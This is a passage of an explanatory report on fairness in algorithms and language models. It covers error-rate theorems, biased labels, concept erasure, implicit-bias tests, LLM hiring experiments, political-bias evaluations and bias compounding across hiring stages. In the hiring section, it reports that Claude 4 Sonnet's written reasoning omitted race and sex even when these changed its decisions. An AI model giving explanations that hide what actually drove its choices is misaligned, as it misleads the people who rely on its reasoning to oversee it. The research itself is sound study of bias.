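One remedy can also undermine another. Training a separate model for each group makes the system more flexible but gives each model fewer examples to learn from. When Chen and colleagues tried it, this shortage raised error rates in both groups.

### Three limits on fairness

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, June 2026) derives an impossibility theorem from each of these sources. These theorems concern a single ratio, the error rate outside a group divided by the error rate inside it, whereas the theorems on COMPAS depend on a conflict between several fairness measures.

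The theorem on irreducible uncertainty applies when even the best rule makes mistakes about a group. Suppose a group is 20% of the population and no rule can get its error rate below 10%, while the best achievable rate for everyone else is 2%. The lowest possible overall error is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

Since the group's rate can't fall, the only way to equalise the two is to raise the other one.

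| Error in the group (20% of people) | Error for everyone else (80%) | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Among 1,000 people, full equality adds 64 mistakes about the 800 outside the group and prevents none about the 200 inside it. In general, if the ratio of the two rates is ε ≤ 1, the overall error rate must be at least ε times the lowest rate achievable in the group.

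The reasoning is sound, but "irreducible" means irreducible with the inputs the system has. A new medical test might bring the 10% down to 4%. The theorem also doesn't limit the false positive rate considered alone, because a system that flags nobody has a false positive rate of zero in every group. It limits measures such as total error, which a system can't reduce to zero by always giving the same answer.

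For the theorem on finite samples, Than assumes that a perfect rule exists and the data contain no noise, and then constructs, for any learning method, a population on which that method fails. Everyone outside one group belongs to one of several unrelated types, and there are at least twice as many types as training examples. The training data therefore cover at most half the types, and the method's predictions for the rest are no better than chance on average, so it is wrong on average about at least a quarter of these people.

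This result describes the worst case over all possible distributions of data, so no method can be guaranteed to be accurate and fair for every population. A method may still succeed in a particular hospital, where patients resemble one another in ways a model can learn. The lender in the first section faced the same difficulty with the two types of applicant missing from its records.

The theorem is also weaker than the paper's description of it. The proof establishes only that the ratio of error rates is at least one quarter in the worst case, and two equal error rates, whose ratio is 1, satisfy that bound. It therefore doesn't support Than's conclusion that finite data make disparity unavoidable. Than also argues that strict limits on the ratio can require exponentially more data. But at any sample size, the same construction produces a population with a high overall error whether or not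 anyone demands equality, so that demand doesn't cause the difficulty in learning there.

The theorem on limited model classes repeats the first inequality, but replaces the best possible rule with the best rule that a given type of model can represent. For example, high readings on a blood test might signal disease in most people, while low readings signal it in a minority. A model that can only learn "higher means riskier" will misjudge risk in the minority however much data it has. Than notes that a richer model could remove this limit, so the theorem is a reason for developers to change the model rather than accept the disparity. The paper does not establish how large any of these effects are in real applications.

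### Levelling down

Raising the error rate for 800 people to match that of the other 200 is an example of levelling down, which achieves equality by making a better-served group worse off without helping the worse-served one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Its developers could change the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk", which would catch more cancers but cause more false alarms. If a gap remained when further changes would cause too many false alarms, the developers could close it by changing some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". The two detection rates would then match, but only because the system missed more cancers in white patients.

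Many standard methods do something similar without anyone intending it. They are designed to find the most accurate system that treats the groups equally. Changing a nearly 50-50 prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups have such predictions, so the most accurate solution raises one group's rate and lowers the other's until they meet. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and both reached parity this way. Developers often report only the difference between groups, which hides the decline. The paper also cites image recognition research by Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods narrowed the gap in detection while lowering the average detection rate for every group.

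A loss to the better-off group is levelling down only if it helps no one else. The hospital's care programme had limited places, so offering one to a sicker Black patient might mean withdrawing it from a healthier white patient. Missing a white patient's cancer is levelling down because it does nothing for Black patients.

### When the labels themselves are biased

Error rates compare a system's predictions with recorded outcomes. If the records are less accurate for one group than for another, equal measured error rates are weak evidence that the system is equally accurate for both.

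Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 400 who commit an offence. Police arrest all 400 in group A but only 200 in group B. In both groups, a system flags 70% of the people who were arrested and 30% of the people who weren't. Measured against arrests, its error rates are the same for both groups. But 200 of the unarrested people in group B are offenders. If the system flags them at the same 30% rate as other unarrested people, it flags 140 + 60 = 200 of group B's 400 offenders, compared with 280 of group A's. Measured against actual offences, its false negative rate is 50% for group B and 30% for group A.

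*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that if recording errors are equally common in every group, a system with equal error rates on the records also has equal error rates on the true outcomes. If recording errors are more common in some groups, a system can look fair on the records when it is not.

American arrest data has this problem. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests much less distortion.

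Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed the COMPAS data, assuming that Black and white defendants reoffended at the same rate. The 12-point difference in recorded rates would then be due to white defendants who reoffended without being arrested. How this changes the error rates depends on those defendants' risk scores. With ProPublica's figures, the researchers' formulas give the following range for white defendants.

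| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, as recorded | 44.9% | 28.0% |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23.5% | 47.7% |
| White defendants, if all hidden reoffenders had low scores | about 29% | about 60% |
| White defendants, if all hidden reoffenders had high scores | about 5% | about 36% |

Any assumption that brings one pair of rates closer together pushes the other pair further apart, and under most assumptions in between, the disparities are larger than the recorded ones. So unequal base rates may not fully explain the unequal error rates in COMPAS, although some readers of the impossibility theorems have supposed they do. The analysis assumes that police make no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants are complete. Fogliato and colleagues call both assumptions implausible in practice, but report that the results stay qualitatively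 the same without the second.

Correcting biased labels requires some knowledge of how they went wrong. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) keeps the recorded labels but gives some training examples more weight than others, so that the model comes closer to what it would have learned from the true labels. The true labels are usually unavailable, so any such correction rests on assumptions about how the recorded ones differ from them. A system's own decisions may also distort the records it later learns from. Obermeyer and colleagues could partly avoid this problem because they had laboratory results and blood pressure readings to compare with the cost data, and these also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Courts have no comparable test for offences that never led to an arrest.

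## What happens when developers try to remove bias from language models?

Developers of a hospital or court algorithm can change the outcome it is trained to predict or delete one of its inputs. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no column for race or sex to delete. It learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it picks up the associations in that text, including stereotypes. To counter a stereotype, developers have to find it inside the model and remove it, train the model not to act on it, or instruct the model to ignore it.

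Researchers first tried to remove bias from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words so that words with similar uses get similar lists. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues took pairs such as "he" and "she", found the direction in which the pairs mostly differed, and removed that direction from the vectors of other words. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found in 2019 that this left the clusters of stereotyped words largely intact, as Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) recount in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*. For example, "nurse" might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he" but still be close to "receptionist", so a program could infer the stereotype from nearby words.

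### Erasing a concept

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, turned the same idea into a method with a mathematical guarantee. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, known as activations. Suppose a researcher has the activations for thousands of short biographies and knows the sex of each person. A linear classifier tries to predict sex by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Belrose and colleagues proved that if men and women have the same average activations, training such a classifier gains nothing over giving everyone the same answer. The converse also holds, so the method only has to equalise the averages. It does this in three steps, which together change the activations as little as possible:

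1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction ("whitening").
2. Remove the directions that correlate with sex.
3. Reverse the rescaling.

In symbols, an activation *x* becomes

*x* − W⁺PW(*x* − μ),

where μ is the average activation, W does the whitening, P picks out the directions that correlate with sex, and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose that after erasure the men's activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the women's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear classifier learns nothing about gender from them. But a program that multiplies the two numbers gets 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear classifier would damage other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose.

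They tried the method on BERT, an early language model, using a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies. For each profession, they compared how often the classifier was right for women and for men. The typical gap fell from 0.198 before erasure to 0.084 afterwards, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Then they refitted the classifier to the erased activations. Accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement.

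This is consistent with the guarantee, because erasure makes a linear classifier's average score the same for men and women overall, while the gap compares men and women within one profession. When a profession employs many more women than men, these two kinds of equality generally conflict, for the same reason that equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates.

Erasing a concept can also worsen a model's predictions when the model relies on that concept. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, and its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69. The effect of erasing gender would likewise depend on how much a model uses it for legitimate purposes, such as matching pronouns to names.

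### Side effects on other biases

Ferrara had warned that an engineer who corrects one bias doesn't know what else has changed. Chand and colleagues, including Ferrara, tested this on ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They applied four debiasing methods to each model, targeting gender, profession, race and religion bias in turn. After each of the 160 experiments, they measured all four biases.

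| Method | What it does | Runs in which the targeted stereotype score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Logit steering | Subtracts a bias direction at the second-to-last layer | 35% |
| Activation patching | Makes the same subtraction at the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Prompt debiasing | Adds an instruction to avoid the stereotype, with examples | 45% |
| BiasEdit | Alters a small part of the model's parameters | 72.5% |

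The measurements came from StereoSet, a benchmark that offers a model three ways to continue a sentence. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", one continuation repeats a stereotype about English skills, one contradicts it, and one is about dogs. The coherence score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers at least one of the relevant continuations to the irrelevant one. The stereotype score is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is the ideal. A combined score rewards both:

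combined = coherence × min(stereotype, 100 − stereotype) / 50.

A model with a coherence score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 72. If debiasing lowers the stereotype score to 55 but coherence drops to 78, the combined score falls to 70.2, even though the model now favours stereotypes less.

The combined score improved significantly on the targeted bias in only 20.6% of experiments. It got significantly worse on untargeted biases in 31.5% of evaluations. Methods aimed at race lowered the race score by an average of 1.70 points and the profession score by an average of 3.20. Seven of the ten models became less coherent on average, and the smaller models generally lost the most coherence.

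These results are a good reason to test more than the bias a method targets, which researchers often fail to do. In the review by Ghosh and Wilson, 151 of 189 papers dealt with gender bias, and only 20 gave advice on applying their findings in real systems. But Chand and colleagues go too far when they conclude that "every debiasing intervention comes with trade-offs", since more than two-thirds of their evaluations of untargeted biases showed no significant harm. Some of the harm they found was a loss of coherence rather than more stereotyping. The religion test also has only 78 items, so a changed preference on one item moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points.

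### What models associate and what they decide

Companies that sell language models rely heavily on further training, in which people or other models rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that score well. This works on direct questions. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 ambiguous questions that invite a stereotyped guess, and it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

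They then adapted a psychological test of implicit bias, meaning associations that people show indirectly even when they hold egalitarian views. The model receives a shuffled list of words and must attach one of two group labels to each. In one run, GPT-4 attached "boy" to five of seven science words and "girl" to five of seven humanities words. The score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1:

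5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43.

A score of 1 means that every word followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall lean. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

Newer models still show implicit bias. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that models showed no bias when asked directly but consistently tended to attach negative words to "transgender" in the association test. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) measured how strongly models link words from a multiethnic Dutch street dialect to names associated with a particular ethnic background. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, among the highest of the models tested. Part of such a score may reflect accurate knowledge of who speaks the dialect.

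Letting a model reason before it answers reduces implicit bias in some cases. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) ran the association test on 15 stereotypes with and without reasoning.

| Model family | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
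| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT row compares two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop. The Claude row compares one model with reasoning on and off. Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause", which is neutral but tends to appear near bad things, and reasoning did not reduce those associations. This suggests that reasoning helps some models recognise and avoid a social stereotype, while the underlying associations remain.

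A model can also answer well when a question names a group but make mistakes when the question only implies it. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) replaced group labels with characteristics that imply them. On questions without enough information to answer, the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 0.97 to 0.76, and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini fell further. The three models guessed when they should have declined to answer, although their guesses followed stereotypes less than those of open-weight models.

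Whether these associations harm anyone depends on how the models use them. Bai and colleagues asked models to divide two roles between two people. In one example, a married couple, Julia and Ben, would each lead a workshop, one on weddings and the other on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. Across the eight models, the decisions leaned towards stereotypes, though less strongly than the word associations did.

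*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found almost no advantage for applicants with elite surnames in more recent models. Eight models estimated how likely people with various Chilean surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. They put the probability 6 to 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. The models then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, with identical qualifications under different surnames. For five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the results ruled out a difference larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored the applicants almost identically even though it had the strongest association between surnames and status. The results for the other three models were less certain, but none showed a large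 advantage for elite names.

The two designs probably explain much of the difference. The models had to give Julia and Ben different roles with little but their names to distinguish them, whereas the Chilean applicants came with four kinds of relevant evidence. A stereotype can influence a decision more when there is little other evidence. The correlation between association and decision was only 0.20 across the eight models, but with so few models the true figure could be quite different. Still, a high association score is weak evidence that a model will treat people unfairly, and a developer who wants to know whether it does has to test its decisions directly.

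### Hiring tests with realistic detail

Tests of decisions can also mislead if they are simpler than the real task. Earlier researchers gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, and found that telling the models not to discriminate removed the gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this and then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. Under the same instructions, adding text from Meta's careers page produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and widened the gap for the open model Mistral Small from 2 points to 11.

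The gaps were hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, the racial gap disappeared, but it came back when the employer asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Hiding names was not enough, because models also responded to membership in a historically Black college's alumni network.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. Its written reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of these cases.

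Their remedy was to edit the activations of open models. For each layer, they computed the average activations for two groups, such as Black and white applicants, and took the difference as the "race direction". Then they moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction. If one group averages 4 and the other 10, every activation moves to 7, wherever it started. For an activation *v*, a direction *u* of length 1 and a midpoint *b*, the edited activation is

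*v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. Karvonen and Marks had computed the directions from simple synthetic examples, yet the edit worked on real résumés and also reduced the gap that came from college membership. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small to 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder version, which set the value along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

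Chand and colleagues had much less success with a similar geometric method. They edited at most five layers of smaller models, and they measured preferences between sentences rather than hiring decisions, so the two results don't contradict each other. Karvonen and Marks also examined only two races and two sexes, and their tests can't show whether the edit made some other bias worse. An employer who rents a commercial model usually can't make such an edit, because only the developer has access to the activations.

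### When equal outputs distort

Whenever gaps appeared in these hiring tests, they favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. In the best-known American experiment of this kind, by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, employers had favoured applicants with white-sounding names. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page might explain the reversal, but the gap remained when they deleted that language. Training against discrimination may have overcorrected, much as Google's adjustment to its image generator did, though Karvonen and Marks's experiments don't establish the cause. A developer who checks only for bias against the traditionally disadvantaged group would miss this gap.

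Equalising what a model says about groups can also make it less accurate, as with the even split of men and women in an image search for chief executives. StereoSet's ideal score of 50 carries a similar risk, because it rewards a model for rating a stereotype and its opposite as equally likely. The consequences are more serious in medicine, where a model that can no longer represent a patient's sex is limited in the same way as one whose developers deleted sex from the inputs.

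Karvonen and Marks avoid part of this problem by setting a narrower goal. They want race and sex to stop influencing hiring decisions, and they accept that the model may still encode which jobs people associate with women. The results from Chile suggest that recent models can retain this information and still treat applicants alike. Removing every association is much harder, and fair decisions don't seem to require it.

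### Political even-handedness

Political bias is harder to define because people disagree about what an unbiased answer would contain. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discuss contentious topics. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, many gave answers that more users trusted. But an answer can seem slanted and still be accurate, so perceptions alone can't show whether a model is biased.

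In late 2025, during what Fortune (2025) described as a Trump administration campaign against "woke AI", two leading developers published their own measurements. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, each phrased from five political angles. A grader, itself a GPT-5 model, looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
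- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to answer without good reason

On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more bias, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Most of the bias appeared in answers to emotionally charged questions, and charged liberal questions produced more of it than charged conservative ones.

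OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as two requests for essays defending rival health policies. A Claude model judged whether both requests in a pair got equally helpful answers. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The conditions differed because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions to be balanced and GPT-5 ran with no standing instructions.

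GPT-5, used as a second grader, agreed with the Claude grader on 92% of even-handedness ratings, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But graders can agree on how to apply a standard even if the standard is wrong, and the two models sometimes interpreted it differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, the lowest-scoring model.

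Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that political neutrality can only be approximated, and the companies' own findings fit that view. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero on its scale. Anthropic concedes that the more dimensions a test includes, the fewer models will pass, a problem that fairness checklists share. Johnson (2026) argues more generally in *Measuring the Machine* that benchmarks reflect the values of the people who design them. The measurements are still useful for finding problems that developers can fix and that count as failures by almost anyone's standard, such as a model writing three paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other.

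Bias is harder to remove when the evidence favours one side. Anthropic's grader checks whether both answers offer similarly strong evidence, but if one position has much better support, a model can meet that test only by overstating the weaker case or understating the stronger one. Anthropic also tells Claude to be factually accurate, and to make the best case for "most viewpoints" when asked. Someone has to decide which viewpoints to exclude, and people on opposite sides of a dispute may disagree about that.

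## How does a small bias grow across several selection stages?

Karvonen and Marks cut the gaps in language models' hiring decisions to under 2.5 percentage points. An employer might accept a gap that small in one decision, but most employers make several decisions before they hire anyone, as they screen résumés, set tests, hold interviews and choose among finalists.

Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs through a five-stage process. At each stage, 50% of the remaining group A applicants pass, compared with 47.5% of the remaining group B applicants.

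| After stage | Left from group A | Left from group B | B's survival rate ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 2,256 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 1,072 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 625 | 509 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 313 | 242 | 0.77 |

At each of the five stages, group B's pass rate is 95% of group A's, which is well within the four-fifths rule. The process as a whole fails the rule because the ratios multiply, and 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. The combined ratio would drop below 0.8 after twelve stages if the ratio at each stage were 0.98, and after three if it were 0.90.

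The disparity grows this way only if every stage favours group A. If only the first stage did, and the other four passed both groups at the same rate, the ratio of group B's overall pass rate to group A's would stay at 0.95. Even with bias at all five stages, the gap in percentage points shrinks from 2.5 after the first stage to 0.7 after the fifth, because only 3.1% of group A and 2.4% of group B remain by then.

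An employer could truthfully report these results as five ratios of 0.95 or as one overall ratio of 0.77. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) finds that regulations do not make clear whether the four-fifths rule applies at screening, at interview or at final hiring. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of "the automated tool", which is hard to identify when one product reads the résumés, another ranks them and the employer sets the cut-off.

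### Who is left after a biased stage

The table assumes that pass rates stay at 50% and 47.5%. In practice, a biased stage changes who reaches the next one. If people in group B have to do better to pass, those who pass will be stronger on average than those who pass from group A, and a later stage that judges merit should pass a larger share of them.

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test for discrimination in 1957. If the members of one group who get through a selection go on to outperform the others who get through, the selection was probably biased against that group. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, cites a study of early-stage investment that found this pattern. Among the start-ups that a given male investor showed interest in, those led by women did better. Such averages can mislead if the groups already differed in quality before the selection.

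How much a later selection stage reduces an earlier stage's bias depends on which applicants the earlier stage removed. Suppose two groups each have 100 strong and 100 weak applicants. The first stage is biased, while the second is fair and passes 80% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones from either group.

| | First stage favours A's weak applicants | First stage favours A regardless of merit |
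|---|---|---|
| Group A after stage 1 | 100 strong, 60 weak | 80 strong, 80 weak |
| Group B after stage 1 | 100 strong, 20 weak | 60 strong, 60 weak |
| Ratio after stage 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Group A after stage 2 | 86 | 72 |
| Group B after stage 2 | 82 | 54 |
| Ratio after stage 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

An auditor who checked only the first stage couldn't tell these two cases apart. In one, the second stage rejects most of the weak applicants whom the first stage favoured. In the other, many strong applicants from group B never reach the second stage, so they don't benefit even if it is fair. Interviewers who mark a group down slightly are closer to the first case because they mostly affect people near the borderline, while a filter that rejects anyone with an employment gap is closer to the second.

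Arbuzov simulated a version with six biased stages. Each stage passes half of the remaining applicants, and every judge gives one group the same small bonus. At the first stage, the favoured group's pass rate is 6.8 points higher. By the end, the favoured group makes up 61% of the survivors, outnumbering the other by 1.56 to 1. The ratio would have been 2.3 to 1 if the first-stage advantage had repeated at every stage, but the gap in pass rates shrank to 1.6 points by the sixth stage, even though the judges were just as biased. Someone auditing only the last stage would find it almost fair, although the other group survives the whole process at only 64% of the favoured group's rate.

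Changing the judges between stages can also help, if they don't all lean the same way. Suppose each judge shifts the ratio by a factor of 0.95, at random for or against group B. Independent shifts partly cancel, so after five stages the ratio has typically shifted by a factor of about 0.95^√5 ≈ 0.89, or the equivalent in B's favour, rather than the 0.77 that results when all five shifts go against B. An employer loses this benefit by using one language model to score the résumé, the written test and the interview transcript, because a bias toward a certain style of writing then counts three times.

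### Simulated careers

Promotion is a longer series of selections than hiring, and researchers have simulated it since the 1990s. The best-known simulation, by Martell, Lane and Emrich (1996), follows employees through a company with eight levels. Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021) recount in *Insidious Nonetheless* that small gender biases in performance ratings were enough to produce a gender disparity in the company's hierarchy.

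These simulations express bias as the share of the variation in ratings that gender explains. Du and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that puts this share at roughly 1% to 5% for hiring decisions. Even at 1%, the average man's rating is 0.2 standard deviations above the average woman's. If a company promotes only people rated more than one standard deviation above the overall average, 18.4% of men and 13.6% of women qualify. The women's rate is 74% of the men's, so a single round of promotion this selective falls below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. Some of the disparity at the top of a simulated company therefore comes from steep cut-offs as well as the number of levels.

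Du and colleagues rebuilt the simulation with more specific biases. Employees work on projects that succeed or fail by coin toss, and they gain or lose credit accordingly. At each round of promotions, 15% of the people at every level leave at random, and those with the most credit at the level below move up. Half of new recruits are women, so without bias every level stays half female. The researchers then added six biases supported by earlier experiments, such as less credit for women when a project succeeds and more blame when a mixed team fails. Gender explained about 2% of the variation in credit, an average difference of 3% between men and women.

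Men came to dominate the upper levels. The most frequent biases mattered most, even though each instance was tiny. "Stretch" projects counted three times as much as ordinary ones and went more often to men. They could transform one person's career but were too rare to change every level. Women who reached the top had a better record of successes than the men there, but this didn't cancel the bias because each new success also earned them less.

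In *Simulating Gender Stratification*, Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) varied company size and added other obstacles. Smaller companies had more women near the top, as expected when fewer competitions separate the bottom from the top. A 5% bias alone left the share of women in upper levels above the researchers' 17% target. They also divided careers into line jobs, which run the main business, and staff jobs, which support it. This division alone reduced women to 25–30% of chief executives. Combined with the 5% bias, it reduced them to 5% in large companies, 8% in medium ones and 10% in small ones.

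*Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald, 2024), a replication of the 1996 simulation, is the main criticism of it. In the replication, men's cumulative advantage took decades of typical promotion cycles to appear, and it depended on a constant gap in average ratings, an equal spread of ratings among men and women, and people leaving at random at a low, steady rate. The bias had less effect when leaving depended more strongly on performance. A difference in the spread of ratings could often matter more than a difference in averages. For example, if men's ratings have the same average as women's but a 20% wider spread, a cut-off 1.5 of the women's standard deviations above the average admits 10.6% of men and 6.7% of women.

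Meldgin and colleagues suggest that developing talent and recognising high performers might do more for women at the top than programmes to reduce rating bias. That advice also comes from a simulation. The replication does not overturn the finding that bias multiplies across stages, but it makes the size of the effect much less certain. To estimate the effect, a company would need its own records on ratings, promotions and departures.

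### When every stage is fair by itself

A selection process can be unfair even if no single stage is biased. Suppose an employer uses two tests, and each would pass 60% of the capable people in both groups if all applicants took it. In group A, the same capable people pass both tests, so 60% of them get through. In group B, the results of the two tests are unrelated among capable people, so only 36% of them get through (60% × 60%).

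An auditor who tries the second test on the full pool will call it fair, but one who looks only at the people who reach it will find that it passes all of group A's capable candidates and 60% of group B's. A vendor usually knows less than the employer about the people who reach the test. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe the same problem in résumé-reading software, which may be unbiased on its own and still contribute to discrimination when an employer connects it to a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off.

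Theorists call this the problem of fairness under composition. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) summarises the main results. Bower and colleagues (2017) showed that a sequence of fair algorithms may not preserve equal opportunity, meaning equal chances for qualified people from each group. Dwork and Ilvento found a similar failure for individual fairness, the requirement that an algorithm treat similar people similarly. Blum and colleagues (2022) proposed an algorithm that satisfies equal opportunity across a whole pipeline. So the problem has at least one solution in theory, but it requires designing the stages together.

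Parasurama and Ipeirotis studied a common corrective measure, a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women. In a hypothetical pool of 700 men and 300 women with the same spread of ability, a screening algorithm shortlists the best 50 of each, and a manager hires 30 people from the shortlist without any gender bias. If the manager ranks people exactly as the algorithm did, the 30 hires are the top 3% of the original pool, about 21 men and 9 women, the same as without the equal shortlist. If the manager's judgement is unrelated to the algorithm's, the expected result is 15 men and 15 women. Real cases lie in between, and the more closely the two judgements agree, the less the equal shortlist increases the number of women hired.

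Parasurama and Ipeirotis tested this with data on nearly 800,000 applicants for more than 3,600 jobs at eight technology firms. Shortlisting equal numbers of women and men did not consistently increase the share of women among hires. The effect varied between types of job, depending mainly on how closely the algorithm's assessments matched the managers'. They propose an algorithm that selects candidates a manager would probably overlook but would still rate as competitive. In their simulations, it increased the number of women hired with little loss of quality. But the managers never saw the altered shortlists, so a field trial could produce different results.

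### What a panel can average out

Employers often put several judges on one stage in the hope that their prejudices will cancel. This works only for the part of a bias that the judges don't share. For *k* judges whose biases have a correlation of ρ, Arbuzov calculates that the panel reduces bias as well as

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. Twelve judges with unrelated biases do the work of twelve. At a correlation of 0.3 they do the work of 2.8, and at 0.9 the work of 1.1. Random error still averages out, and falls to 29% of a single judge's. A panel of people with the same training can therefore give very consistent scores that are almost as biased as one member's. If everyone who might sit on the panel leans the same way, adding members does nothing about that common lean.

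Arbuzov also simulated employers who each use three interviewers, with a group that makes up 35% of applicants. When the interviewers' biases were unrelated, the group's share of hires typically varied between employers by about 11 percentage points (32% of its share of applicants). When the three biases were identical, it varied by about 17.5 points (50%). Giving each interviewer a veto instead of averaging their scores made almost no difference to this variation, although the averaging panels hired slightly better people. An applicant's chances therefore depend less on which employer they approach when each employer's interviewers have different biases, but this advantage shrinks when many employers buy their screening from one vendor.

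A bias can also carry over into later decisions when the people it selects become selectors themselves. In another of Arbuzov's simulations, a team of twelve hires its own replacements, choosing each time from sixty applicants, and every member favours applicants of their own type. A 9–3 majority takes a median of 12 replacements to return to balance with no such preference, 22 if the preference is worth 0.6 standard deviations of applicants' true quality, and 1,331 if it is worth 1.5. Above about 0.9 standard deviations, even a 7–5 majority tends to grow. Giving each type an equal number of seats on the hiring panel removes this effect completely, because the preferences cancel.

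Very little of this model has been tested against real data. It offers explanations for 31 patterns from earlier research, but Arbuzov compares predicted sizes with measured ones for only one. In 2014 the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, and one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the other accepted. The model gives 48.1%, but that calculation starts from the measured correlation between the committees' scores and contains no term for bias, so it can't support the claims about biased panels.

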